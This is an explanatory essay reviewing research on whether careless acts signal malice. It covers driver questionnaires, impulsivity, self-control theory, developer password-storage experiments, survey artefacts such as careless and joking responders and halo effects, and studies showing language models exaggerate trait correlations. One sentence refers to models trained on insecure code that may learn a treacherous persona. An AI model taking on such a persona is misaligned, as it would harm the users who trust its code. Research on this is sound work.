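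Recorded speed is a better check because it can be measured for every driver. People who admit to more violations do drive faster, so their answers about deliberate behaviour are at least partly accurate, whatever the accident figures show. The error scale has less support. New drivers become much safer in their first few years, yet their error scores hardly change, perhaps because people don't notice or remember many of their own mistakes.

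### Absent-minded people

Psychologists call everyday slips cognitive failures. *The Relationship between Negative Affect and Reported Cognitive Failures* lists forgetting appointments, leaving mail unanswered for days, missing street signs and having to reread a passage. The standard measure is a 25-item questionnaire by Broadbent and colleagues, and people who score high on it also tend to report more depression and anxiety. In Big Five terms, that points to neuroticism more than to low agreeableness, and such slips are not evidence of ill will.

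Absent-mindedness does seem to be a lasting and harmful trait. According to *Measuring Failures Proneness*, many studies have found that people's absent-mindedness scores are largely stable and predict accidents and unsafe behaviour at work. But some accident researchers argue that slips are only one of several kinds of failure, and that each kind may need a different remedy. A reminder may help a nurse who forgets to wash her hands, but not one who thinks handwashing is a waste of time.

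This research covers accidents and mood, not whether forgetful people are more callous than others. The main evidence for distinguishing absent-mindedness from antisocial attitudes therefore comes from the driving studies.

### Four kinds of impulsiveness

Impulsiveness seems a more promising link between carelessness and harm, but it too has several parts. The psychologists Whiteside and Lynam distinguished four, known as the UPPS model after their initials. *The impulsive behavior short scale–8 (I-8)* gives their definitions:

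- **Urgency** is the tendency to do rash things when upset. Researchers later added a version for rash acts in a good mood.
- **Lack of premeditation** is acting without planning or considering the consequences.
- **Lack of perseverance** is the inability to stay focused on boring or difficult tasks.
- **Sensation seeking** is enjoying exciting and risky activities.

Urgency and lack of premeditation have the clearest links to antisocial conduct. *Personality disorders and violence*, a review, describes a study in which both correlated with antisocial personality disorder, while sensation seeking did not. Urgency also correlated with so many other personality problems that it may reflect how severe a person's difficulties are overall. The result for premeditation is partly circular, because failure to plan ahead is one of the official criteria for antisocial personality disorder.

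Studies of violence avoid that problem, since hitting someone is not part of the definition of poor planning. *Do different facets of impulsivity predict different types of aggression?* reports that lack of premeditation and sensation seeking were important predictors of general violence, while urgency was the most useful predictor of violence against a partner. *Facets of trait impulsivity and their relationships to developmental trajectories* reports that earlier research found aggression, delinquency and similar problems, taken together, to be most strongly linked to the emotional kinds of impulsiveness.

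None of these findings singles out lack of perseverance, although it is the part closest to sloppy work. A programmer who gets bored and skips the last round of tests is low in perseverance. One who releases code without considering what could go wrong is low in premeditation, and so has more in common with people who get into fights. Similarly, among the parts of conscientiousness, thinking before acting was more clearly linked to dark traits than tidiness or attention to detail was. Either programmer could produce the same unfinished code, so the code is a poor guide to character.

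### The case for one underlying trait

The best-known argument linking carelessness to crime comes from the criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), they observe that most crime is neither planned nor profitable. Like heavy drinking and reckless driving, it offers a quick reward at the risk of bad consequences later. People who give little weight to later consequences will be drawn to all three and will also have more accidents. On this theory, low self-control is a single trait that parents do much to shape, and people's self-control relative to others mostly stays the same after about age 8 to 10.

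If this theory is right, the same short-sightedness causes both indifference and deliberate violation, so it is a mistake to treat them as separate problems. The theory also explains why offenders seldom specialise in one type of crime, and why thieves are more likely than other people to crash their cars.

Substantial statistical evidence links low self-control to antisocial behavior. In 2000, Pratt and Cullen pooled 21 studies and found a correlation above 0.20 between low self-control and crime. Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley (2017), in *It's Time*, pooled 99 studies from the following decade, with more than 500,000 people. After adjusting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.415 when researchers measured self-control and deviance at the same time, and 0.345 when they measured deviance later. At a correlation of 0.415, a person above the median on low self-control has a 64%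 chance of being above the median on deviance. Exaggerated answers are unlikely to explain the result, because studies that relied on self-report found weaker effects than the others.

Vazsonyi and colleagues found smaller correlations, of 0.15 to 0.25, between low self-control and deviance in *Taking stock of self-control*, a meta-analysis of 102 studies covering many kinds of behaviour. The two teams chose different studies and measures, so both ranges are defensible. A chance between 55% and 64% covers both.

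Critics object to the way the theory defines and measures self-control. Ronald Akers argued in 1991 that the theory is circular: if the evidence that people lack self-control is that they commit crimes, then low self-control can't explain the crimes. Researchers can avoid this by asking about attitudes, but Gottfredson and Hirschi prefer to measure self-control by behaviour. The more that behaviour resembles deviance, the less we learn from a correlation between the two.

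The attitude scales have a different problem. The most widely used one, which Grasmick and colleagues published in 1993, measures self-centredness and temper as well as impulsiveness and risk-taking. People therefore score higher for low self-control if they put themselves first even when it harms others, which is close to the definition of the Dark Factor. Some of the correlation with deviance must come from these selfish and hostile answers, and the pooled figures don't show how much comes from carelessness alone.

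The direction of cause is uncertain too. *Bidirectional associations between self-regulation and deviance from adolescence to adulthood* measured 772 people eight times from the age of 10–12 to 30. In adolescence, deviance mainly predicted later problems with self-regulation. Poor self-regulation predicted later deviance only between two measurements in adulthood. Spending time with delinquent friends may make a teenager less disciplined, in which case carelessness is partly an effect of antisocial behaviour.

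The theory is persuasive for people who don't think or care about consequences, but much less so for people who try to be careful and fail. Driving errors don't fall with age as violations do, and a driver who misjudges a gap in traffic isn't choosing a quick reward at the risk of later harm.

### Why programmers write insecure code

Programming gives a more direct example. Secure websites store a scrambled version of each user's password, called a hash, which is hard to turn back into the password. They add random data to each password before scrambling it, so that identical passwords produce different hashes. If a site stores passwords as plain text instead, anyone who steals the database can read them all. A programmer who does this exposes thousands of people to fraud.

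Researchers at the University of Bonn studied why developers so often store passwords insecurely. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) began with 20 computer science students, and *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) expanded the sample to 40. Each student received €100 and had eight hours to build the registration page of a social network. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use, and did not mention security.

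None of the 20 students in the second group stored the passwords securely, compared with 12 of the 20 whom the researchers had asked to do so. Only two of the unprompted students tried. One of them got it working, but then accidentally deleted part of his code and handed in an insecure version. Six of the prompted students never tried either. All six blamed technical difficulties and wanted to get the page working before they made it secure.

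Students may not take a laboratory exercise seriously. Of the 28 who stored passwords insecurely, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. So Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up company and hired 43 freelancers online. In their first submissions, 4 of the 22 freelancers given no instruction about security stored the passwords securely, compared with 13 of the 21 who were given one. Doubling the pay from €100 to €200 had no clear effect, but the groups were only big enough to detect a large effect.

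The researchers then asked 18 of the freelancers whose code was insecure to fix it. Twelve succeeded. One called the job "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes, and another asked for €20 more. The other six chose methods that the researchers did not count as secure. Three used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters and can be reversed by anyone. One of the three was sure that the result would be "very tough to decrypt".

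*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) extended the study to 36 company programmers. They stored passwords securely more often than the students, but instructing them to do so still made a significant difference.

These experiments are good evidence against malice as the usual explanation for insecure code. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of ill-natured people. Ill will therefore can't explain why 60% of the students in one group wrote secure code and none in the other did. Programmers who wanted to expose users to fraud would also have had little reason to fix their code when asked.

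The freelancers who trusted Base64 didn't know it was insecure. Many of the others neglected security because they were rushing, or at least focused narrowly on getting the page to work. Some may have been indifferent. Several said it was the client's job to request security, and the one who wanted another €20 evidently knew that something was missing. But leaving out a feature the client hasn't ordered is very different from wanting to harm the client's users.

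### How much does a careless act tell us about malice?

We can use the freelancers to put a limit on it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a programmer is malicious, given that the code is insecure, is

P(malicious given insecure) = P(insecure given malicious) × P(malicious) / P(insecure)

The first term on the right is at most 1, so the answer is at most the share of programmers who are malicious divided by the share who write insecure code.

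Suppose that 5% of programmers are malicious, a figure made up for the example. Without a security instruction, 18 of 22 freelancers (82%) delivered insecure code at first. Such code is very weak evidence of malice because most well-meaning programmers write it too. Seeing it could raise the probability of malice from 5% to at most 6%. With the instruction, 8 of 21 delivered insecure code, and the limit rises to 13%. Both limits assume that every malicious programmer writes insecure code, and the probabilities would be lower if some didn't.

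Few well-meaning programmers would knowingly hide a security hole in code they hand to a customer who trusts it. When someone does, the limit no longer rules out a high probability of malice, although greed or pressure from a boss could also be the reason. The distinction between careless and deliberate acts also applies to the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, since the training examples could suggest either a sloppy programmer or a treacherous one.

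No study seems to have directly correlated the security of people's code with their antisocial traits. The Bonn researchers tested the effects of instructions, pay and experience, but not of personality. We don't have even a rough estimate of how many of the programmers who plant security holes on purpose also wish others harm in general.

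## How much of a measured correlation comes from the way it is measured?

Random error makes trait correlations look weaker than they are, by a fifth to a third in most of the pooled figures given so far. Other measurement flaws often make correlations look stronger. Some people tick boxes without reading the questions or jokingly report crimes they didn't commit, and many rate anyone they like as both hard-working and kind. In studies of work habits and bad behaviour, most of these flaws make careless people look more antisocial than they are.

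### Random error

A person who fills in the same conscientiousness questionnaire on Monday and Friday will get slightly different scores, perhaps because she misread an item or slept badly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from such random error. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75, three quarters of the variation between people reflects lasting differences and the rest is random error.

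The noise in one score has nothing to do with the noise in another, so it doesn't change how far the two traits rise and fall together. But it does spread the scores out, and the correlation formula divides by that spread. The result is attenuation, the weakening of a measured correlation by random error:

observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction for attenuation:

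true r = observed r / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose two traits correlate at 0.30 on questionnaires that each have a reliability of 0.75. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40. A language model whose simulated people showed a correlation of 0.40 would have reproduced the corrected human correlation.

In the pooled figures from Wilmot and colleagues, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between conscientiousness and agreeableness from 0.27 to 0.35, which implies reliabilities of about 0.77. The correction has a larger effect on the correlation between conscientiousness and irresponsible behaviour at work, which goes from −0.25 to −0.37. This suggests that ratings and records of behaviour at work are noisier than personality questionnaires.

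The correction deals only with random error. If two questionnaires share a bias, such as people's wish to look good, dividing by 0.75 also enlarges the part of the correlation that comes from the bias. If the bias contributed 0.10 of the original 0.30, it contributes 0.13 of the corrected 0.40. A corrected correlation can therefore be further from the true value than the raw one.

### People who don't read the questions

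Between 5% and 15% of survey responses may be noticeably careless, according to *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists. For *More than just noise* (2026), Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan surveyed 1,112 Turkish university students about sustainable development. An instruction hidden among the items told students to choose "Neutral", but 126 (11%) chose something else.

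Random answers can weaken correlations by adding noise. In the Turkish survey, correlations with related questionnaires became modestly stronger once the researchers removed the careless students. But *Insufficient effort responding* (Huang, Liu and Bowling, 2015) showed that careless answers can also strengthen correlations, or create them where none exist. This happens when attentive people's average answer is far from the middle of the scale, as it is for almost any question about serious misconduct.

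In this example with made-up numbers, a survey asks 2,600 people whether they have ever started a fire to cause damage and whether they have ever hurt an animal for fun. 2,500 of them read the questions and answer truthfully, and 2% of this group say yes to each question. The other 100 tick yes or no at random.

| Group | Yes to both | Only fire | Only animals | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
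| 2,500 attentive people | 1 | 49 | 49 | 2,401 | 0 |
| 100 random answerers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| All 2,600 | 26 | 74 | 74 | 2,426 | 0.23 |

Answers to the questions about arson and hurting animals are unrelated among attentive people and among random answerers, yet they correlate at 0.23 in the whole sample. So few attentive people say yes to either question that random answerers make up half of those who say yes to arson. Half of these random answerers also say yes to hurting animals.

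The general rule uses covariance, which is a correlation before we divide by the spread of the scores. If c is the share of people who answer at random, and g₁ and g₂ are the gaps between their average and the attentive people's average on each item, then

covariance in everyone = (1 − c) × covariance in attentive people + c × (1 − c) × g₁ × g₂

Random answers only weaken the correlation between items that about half of attentive people agree with, because people answering at random agree with them at about the same rate. Random answers raise the correlation between two rare behaviours, because people answering at random report both more often than attentive people do.

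The gaps between attentive and random answerers have opposite signs if one questionnaire measures conscientiousness, where most people rate themselves above the midpoint, and the other measures antisocial behaviour, where most people score near the bottom. Random answerers then appear both less conscientious and more antisocial than attentive people. Suppose that 10% of people answer at random, and that attentive people average one standard deviation above them on conscientiousness and one and a half below them on antisocial behaviour. If scores are equally spread in both groups, the whole sample shows a correlation of about −0.12 even when the two traits are unrelated among attentive people. That is half the pooled correlation of −0.24 reported earlier. But the pooled figure also includes interviews and official records, which random answering affects much less, so this doesn't mean that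 half of it is false.

Marjanovic, Struthers and colleagues (2017) cite Credé (2010), who showed that random answers from as few as 5% of people can change the size and even the direction of a correlation. King, Kim and McCabe (2018), in *Random responses inflate statistical estimates in heavily skewed addictions data*, warn of the same problem in research on drug use, where most people's honest answer is "never".

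Random answers are especially likely to inflate correlations between the dark traits, because few people agree with callous statements. *A Simulator of the Degree to Which Random Responding Leads to Biases* (Holtzman and Donnellan, 2017) found in a simulation that random answers raised the correlation between narcissism and psychopathy by 0.16. The increase depends on how many random answerers a simulation includes. Still, the dark traits usually correlate at only 0.25 to 0.50, so an error of 0.16 would be a large part of the evidence for a common core.

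Some careless people choose the same answer to every item, which raises the correlations between different questionnaires, as *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* explains. Researchers try to catch such people by reversing some items, so that "strongly agree" sometimes means high conscientiousness and sometimes low.

Careless answering may also be partly a personality trait. Ertuna and colleagues report that Bowling and colleagues found in 2016 that conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability help predict who answers carelessly, and that carelessness is somewhat consistent over time. Other researchers regard it as mainly a temporary state that depends on the survey and the surroundings. If Bowling and colleagues are right, a random answerer's low conscientiousness score may be roughly accurate, even though the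 high antisocial score is produced by the random answering. Removing such people from a study would then remove the false antisocial scores, but also some of the least conscientious people in the sample.

Asking someone else to rate the person's behaviour may not fully solve the problem. Huang, Bowling and colleagues argue in *Confounding Effects of Insufficient Effort Responding Across Survey Sources* (2024) that careless answers can distort correlations even when the two measures come from different people. This could happen if employees who rush through a personality questionnaire also rush their work, and their supervisors notice.

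### People who answer as a joke

Suppose nobody in the example answers at random, and 25 teenagers claim both arson and cruelty to animals because they find it funny. They make up only 1% of the sample, but they raise the correlation from 0 to 0.33, more than the 100 random answerers did.

Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, studied teenagers who give extreme and possibly untruthful answers to several questions in a survey. According to the Illinois News Bureau, 80% of those with the most extreme patterns of answers said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or unsure of their sexuality, and 75% said they had a physical disability, compared with 1% and 2% of those with more moderate patterns. If teenagers falsely claim both to belong to a minority and to use heroin, researchers may overestimate drug use among actual members of that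 minority.

Asking about something that doesn't exist is a better test of whether someone is joking than looking for an extreme pattern of answers. Extreme answers can be true, and deleting everyone who reports many rare things would also delete the most troubled teenagers. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* describes a Norwegian survey of nearly 12,000 school students that included an invented drug called Zetacyclin. Students who said they had bought and used it also reported disproportionately heavy use of heroin and LSD. Because few people use these drugs, the liars critically affected the national estimates.

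### Good impressions and overlapping questions

People who read every question and answer sincerely can still produce misleading correlations. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, give five reasons why two ratings of a person may correlate. The two characteristics may have a common cause, or one may cause the other, and these are the explanations psychologists usually want to study. But the words for the characteristics may also overlap in meaning, the rater's liking for the person may affect both ratings, or the rater may prefer high numbers.

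Psychologists call the effect of liking a halo. Someone who likes a colleague may rate her as both diligent and harmless, having seen little evidence of either. If liking is the only reason why two ratings are related, their correlation is the product of their separate correlations with liking:

r = r(rating 1, liking) × r(rating 2, liking)

If ratings of two unrelated traits each correlate at 0.4 with how much the rater likes the person, the traits will appear to correlate at 0.16. When people rate themselves, the same effect comes from how much they like themselves or want others to like them.

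The same formula applies to the driving questionnaire described earlier, on which errors and deliberate violations correlated at 0.52. If that correlation came entirely from some drivers rating every item higher, this habit would have to correlate at 0.72 (the square root of 0.52) with each score. That is implausibly high, so the habit probably explains some of the correlation but not all of it.

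Social desirability is how good or bad a trait sounds. Borkenau and Ostendorf (1989), in *Descriptive consistency and social desirability in self- and peer reports*, found that people often claim two favourable traits that contradict each other, such as being firm and being lenient. People who described themselves most favourably also rated themselves as more conscientious and less neurotic. Their peers agreed with these ratings, so a flattering self-description may be partly accurate.

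The strength of the halo effect varies between countries. *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (Schimmack and Oishi, 2020) compared Americans with Japanese people and found that the effect strongly influenced how the Americans described themselves. After the researchers corrected for it, the Japanese came out as more conscientious than the Americans.

Overlapping questions are a simpler problem. For example, Leising and colleagues note that ratings of "punctual" and "reliable" may both depend on how many minutes late a person usually arrives, so they would correlate even if lateness had nothing to do with any other habit. Several of the human correlations in earlier sections have this weakness, including those for psychopathy and self-control. Researchers can remove the overlapping questions, but then they may no longer be measuring the trait as most people understand it.

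### Is there a general factor of personality?

If diligent people also tended to be kind, calm and sociable, one underlying quality might explain it. In 2007 Janek Musek extracted such a general factor from Big Five questionnaires in three samples, and it correlated with self-esteem and life satisfaction. Later studies linked the factor to job performance, though those studies also often relied on self-reports.

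Comparing raters gives the strongest evidence against this idea. Chang and colleagues (2012) pooled 45 samples that included both self-ratings and ratings by others. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.16 when they came from the same outside rater, but at only 0.04 when they came from two different outside raters and 0.03 when one was a self-rating. So most of the apparent relationship existed only within a single rater's answers. Some of that may still be real, because a brother and a colleague see the same person in different places, and that person may be both lazier and ruder at home.

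Bäckström and Björklund (2016) rewrote questionnaire items in more neutral language, so that neither answer sounded much better than the other. The general factor's share of the variation in people's total scores fell from 53% to 27%. Pettersson and colleagues (2012) asked people to describe themselves with sets of four words such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". The general factor grouped favourable words together, such as "assertive" and "modest", even when their meanings were nearly opposite. That pattern would come from a wish to sound good rather than from any ordinary behaviour.

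Leising and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the general factor is the rater's attitude towards the person being rated. Defenders of the factor can reply that the correlations between different raters are small but not zero. Some researchers suggest that these remaining correlations reflect how badly a person's life is going, whatever the cause. William Revelle argues more broadly in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* that psychologists too readily treat a statistical factor as a real thing without testing other models. On this evidence, a single underlying trait of goodness explains very little of how people differ.

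The dispute affects the human benchmark for conscientiousness and agreeableness, which correlate at 0.27 in data that come mostly from questionnaires. Halo probably accounts for some of that correlation, but Chang's figures cover many pairs of traits, so we can't tell from them how much. The earlier estimate of conscientiousness's own link with antisocial behaviour, −0.16 after controlling for agreeableness, relies on the 0.27. If the true figure were 0.10 and nothing else changed, the estimate would be −0.22. But halo may also have strengthened the two traits' correlations with antisocial behaviour, in which case the −0.16 could already be too strong.

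### Do people exaggerate which traits go together?

People who rate others may rely on their implicit personality theories, which are unspoken beliefs about which traits go together. Simply Psychology's *Implicit Personality Theory* gives the example of someone who associates sternness with coldness or humour with intelligence. In 1968 Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan studied these beliefs by asking people to sort trait words by which ones belong to the same person. The words fell mainly along two dimensions, from socially good to socially bad and from intellectually good to intellectually bad. David Schneider published a review of the research in 1973.

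These beliefs are a problem only if they are inaccurate, and in the 1970s the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that they mostly are. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, people who rate others from memory confuse words that are similar in meaning with behaviours that occur together. For example, a rater who remembers that a boy was loud infers that he must also have been talkative.

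In a study Theodore Newcomb published in 1931, observers at a summer camp recorded the behaviour of 30 boys as it happened and later rated the same boys from memory. The correlation between loudly expressing delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table was 0.08 in the records and 0.92 in the ratings. Across the ten pairs formed from five such behaviours, the average correlation was 0.16 in the records and 0.76 in the ratings. The observers also agreed almost as well about behaviours that at most one of them had seen, such as making one's bed, as about behaviours that many had seen. They can't all have remembered what they never saw, so they must have been filling in the gaps in similar ways.

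Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies of this type in 1979. For each pair of behaviours, they compared the correlation in the recorded behaviour, the correlation in ratings made from memory, and the similarity in meaning between the two descriptions. The correlations in the ratings matched the similarities in meaning well (0.75) but matched the correlations in the recorded behaviour poorly (0.25). They concluded that people's belief in stable traits comes more from language than from experience.

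Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, objected that the records were flawed. Observers usually had to put each act into a single category. If a father encouraged his son and the observer recorded "praise", the act didn't count as "encouragement", even though it was both. This rule pushes the correlations between similar categories towards zero or below.

To test the objection, they showed eight psychology graduate students 32 sentences about eight imaginary men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four of the students chose the one trait out of eight that best described each act. The other four rated each act on all eight traits. Afterwards, all the students rated the men from memory.

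| Match between | Seven earlier studies | Romer and Revelle, one category per act | Romer and Revelle, every act rated on all traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from memory and word meaning | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate records and word meaning | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Immediate records and ratings from memory | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had found appeared again among the students who chose one category, but not among those who rated every trait. If word meaning affected only their immediate ratings, and memory only preserved those ratings, the match between memory and meaning should have been 0.71 × 0.91, or 0.65. It was 0.63, so there is no sign that memory added further distortion.

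An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the men were imaginary and the sentences already contained trait words, so the students had little except word meaning to go on. *Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1987) used real behaviour, filming eight groups of six men as they discussed controversial topics. Five judges watched each discussion and then estimated how often each man had behaved in each of 16 ways. Four other judges classified every act as soon as they saw it. Two chose a single category, and two rated how well the act fitted each of the 16. The estimates from memory matched these ratings much better than they matched the single-category records. Borkenau and Ostendorf proposed calling the effect systematic overlap, because one act often belongs to several categories.

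A related study, *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987), also used filmed discussions and asked people directly which behaviours they expected to find together. Their beliefs closely matched the recorded correlations. But when they estimated how likely a person who does one thing is to do another, they gave too little weight to how common each behaviour is. Someone could be right that malice and careless work are correlated and still greatly overestimate how many careless workers are malicious, if they don't allow for how rare malice is.

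These replies refute the claim that remembered traits are mostly fiction. They give weaker evidence that people correctly judge how separate acts are related. When a judge counts a sneer as both ridicule and criticism, the two categories correlate because of that one act. Overlapping categories can't explain a correlation between separate acts, such as skipping a test at work and insulting a neighbour on another day. The studies also covered only sociable and domineering behaviour, mostly in conversation, and didn't measure whether people exaggerate the link between carelessness and cruelty.

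The type of word may matter too. A verb that describes what somebody did, as in "he shouted at the waiter", requires less interpretation than an adjective that describes what somebody is like, as in "he is hostile". Semin and Greenslade argue in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* that similarity of meaning affects the two kinds of word differently.

Psychologists still disagree about how much of the structure of personality lies in people and how much in the way people describe each other. Srivastava, in *The Five-Factor Model Describes the Structure of Social Perceptions*, treats the Big Five as a description of how people see one another. Both extreme positions are hard to defend. Conscientiousness predicts attendance and disciplinary records, which don't depend on anyone's sense of which words are similar. But Chang's figures show that correlations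 between traits are much smaller when the ratings come from different people.

### Behaviour and belief

The same pair of traits can have two correlations. The behavioural correlation is how far people who act in one way also tend to act in the other. The believed correlation is how far people think the two go together. Dice games and attendance records come close to measuring behaviour, while sorting trait words measures only belief. Personality questionnaires measure some of both, because people answer them partly from memory of what they did and partly from a general idea of what they are like.

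A language model can learn both behavioural and believed correlations from text. If a model's correlation is stronger than the behavioural one, the model may have exaggerated what it learned, or it may have accurately copied an exaggerated belief. Suppose a model trained only on the camp observers' later ratings simulated boys whose loudness and talkativeness correlated at 0.92, the same as in those ratings. The model would have reproduced the observers' belief accurately, even though its correlation was much stronger than the one in the boys' behaviour.

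## Do models exaggerate trait correlations when they simulate people?

Large language models usually exaggerate trait correlations. When a model fills in questionnaires on behalf of real people, its answers tend to show stronger correlations between traits than the people's own answers do, by about 40% in one typical result. Even a model that has learned the human correlations perfectly will exaggerate them if it gives every person the most likely answers, because real people often give less likely ones, so the exaggeration need not come from stereotypes. Most of this research is about stress, mood and empathy, and the few results on antisocial traits come from characters that models made up.

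### Answering for 816 people

*From Five Dimensions to Many*, a study from Peking University, used questionnaires that 816 people in China filled in during the Covid pandemic. Each prompt contained one person's ratings of 20 Big Five statements, such as "You get chores done right away". The model then answered as that person on nine other questionnaires, which covered subjects such as stress, anxiety, self-compassion and coping.

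The researchers plotted each pair of scales as a point, with the correlation in real people on the horizontal axis and the correlation in the simulated people on the vertical axis. The amplification slope is the slope of the line that best fits these points. A slope of 1 means the model gets the strength of the correlations right on average, and a higher slope means it exaggerates them.

The slope for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.42, and the points lay close to the line (R² = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Two traits that correlate at 0.30 in people would typically correlate at about 0.43 in Gemini's simulated people. That increase raises the chance that someone above the median on one trait is also above the median on the other from 60% to 64%, according to Dunlap's formula.

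All 12 model versions in the study had slopes above 1, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1. Gemini's slope stayed the same when the researchers asked each question in a separate prompt, so the exaggeration doesn't come from the model making a page of answers fit together.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. They typically began by summing up the person, for example as "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic", and then worked out the answers from that summary. Five models that were given only the summary, without the 20 ratings, still produced slopes between 1.33 and 1.54, so a single impression of the person was enough to produce most of the pattern. Human raters do something similar when they use their implicit personality theory to fill in what they haven't seen.

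### Do models just leave out the noise?

The Peking researchers think the models filter out the random error that weakens correlations between people's scores. If a model's answers contain less of this error, its correlations may be close to those people would show if they answered without random error.

They offer three pieces of evidence. The models' answers had an average reliability of 0.87, against 0.75 for people's, and when the researchers corrected the human correlations for attenuation, the models' slopes fell to around 1. They also picked out 309 people who never answered unusually fast. Correlations in this more attentive group were 1.08 times as strong as in the full sample, an increase in the right direction but only about a fifth of what would be needed to match Gemini's 1.42. Finally, they added random noise to a set of predictions and the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12, though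 those predictions came from an ordinary linear regression, not a language model.

The correction for attenuation is the most important of the three, and its result depends on whose scores we correct. Suppose two of the nine scales correlate at 0.30 in people and at 0.426 in a model, 1.42 times as high. We can use the average reliabilities for both scales.

| Correction | People | Model | Model divided by people |
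|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.426 | 1.42 |
| People only | 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40 | 0.426 | 1.07 |
| Both | 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40 | 0.426 / 0.87 = 0.49 | 1.22 |

The researchers removed random error only from the human data, which eliminates nearly all of the exaggeration. This correction is right for testing whether a model's raw answers look like error-free human data. But to test whether the model correlates the traits themselves too strongly, we should remove random error from both the human and the model data, and then about half of the exaggeration remains.

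Correcting both sides is also unreliable, because the 0.87 is a poor measure of how free a model's answers are from error. It measures how consistently the model answers similar questions about the same person, and a model that takes all its answers from one summary will be very consistent even when the summary is wrong.

### A second test in Taiwan

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, from National Taiwan University, challenges the noise explanation. Its 272 students had answered seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, independence, life satisfaction and loneliness. The researchers gave the model each of the seven on its own, so the results don't depend on starting with the Big Five.

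The researchers tested 14 downloadable models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Half were base models and half were instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The 14 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

In the Qwen and Llama families, small models understated the human correlations and larger ones exaggerated them. The slope rose from 0.52 for the smallest Qwen instruct model to 1.53 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and from 0.53 for the smallest Llama to 1.35 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Instruct models, which are trained further to be useful as assistants, had slopes 0.22 higher on average than the base models they came from.

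After the researchers corrected the human correlations for attenuation, models with at least 7 billion parameters still had slopes of 1.19 to 1.39. If random error in people's answers fully explained the apparent exaggeration, the slopes should have been about 1. But the paper's appendix shows that the result depends on which scales are included. The table gives the corrected slopes for these models.

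| Scales included | Pairs of scales | Range of slopes | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 | 0.79 |
| 12 subscales with reliability of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 | 0.92 |
| 9 subscales with reliability of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 subscales with reliability of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 | 1.30 |
| 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 | 1.26 |

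When all 16 subscales are included, the larger models seem to understate the human correlations. The researchers attribute this to the Big Five questionnaire, which has only two questions per trait. Its agreeableness scale has an estimated reliability of 0.30. Correcting for measurement error about doubles the correlation between that scale and one with a reliability of 0.80, and underestimating the agreeableness scale's reliability would make the corrected human correlation too high.

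That is a good reason to distrust the first row, but the rows that show exaggeration also have weaknesses. One uses only ten pairs. The other gives each questionnaire a single score, which is hard to interpret when one questionnaire covers all of the Big Five and another covers both good and bad moods. The exaggeration disappears with the nine reasonably reliable subscales. The study clearly shows that larger models exaggerate the correlations in people's raw scores, but it doesn't settle whether they exaggerate the correlations between the underlying traits.

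The study also found that models invent a small correlation between traits that are unrelated in people. The height of the fitted line where the human correlation is zero gives a model's typical correlation for such traits, and the median across the 14 models was 0.10. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including a general tendency of models to agree with statements, but they didn't test which is right.

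### Predicting the average person

We can derive a third explanation, which neither team proposes for the models' answers. Suppose that a trait Y depends on a trait X in this way, with both in standard units:

Y = 0.3X + noise

The two traits correlate at 0.3. The noise includes measurement error and everything real about a person that X doesn't reveal, such as their upbringing or the year they have just had.

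Suppose somebody has to guess each person's Y and knows only their X. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.3X. Because 0.3X is just X on a smaller scale, the guesses correlate with X at exactly 1. The true correlation is only 0.3, and the exaggeration occurs even though the guesser knows the true relationship and has no stereotypes.

The effect is milder when there are several clues, such as a person's scores on all of the Big Five. If R is the correlation between the best possible guesses and the true scores, then for each clue X

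r(X, guess) = r(X, Y) / R

The guesses rise and fall with X just as much as the real scores do, but they are less spread out. The correlation formula divides by the spread, so a smaller spread gives a stronger correlation. If R is 0.7, every correlation between a clue and a guess is 1.43 times the correlation between that clue and the real score.

If this explanation is right, models leave out real differences between people that the prompt doesn't reveal, as well as the errors covered by the noise-filtering explanation.

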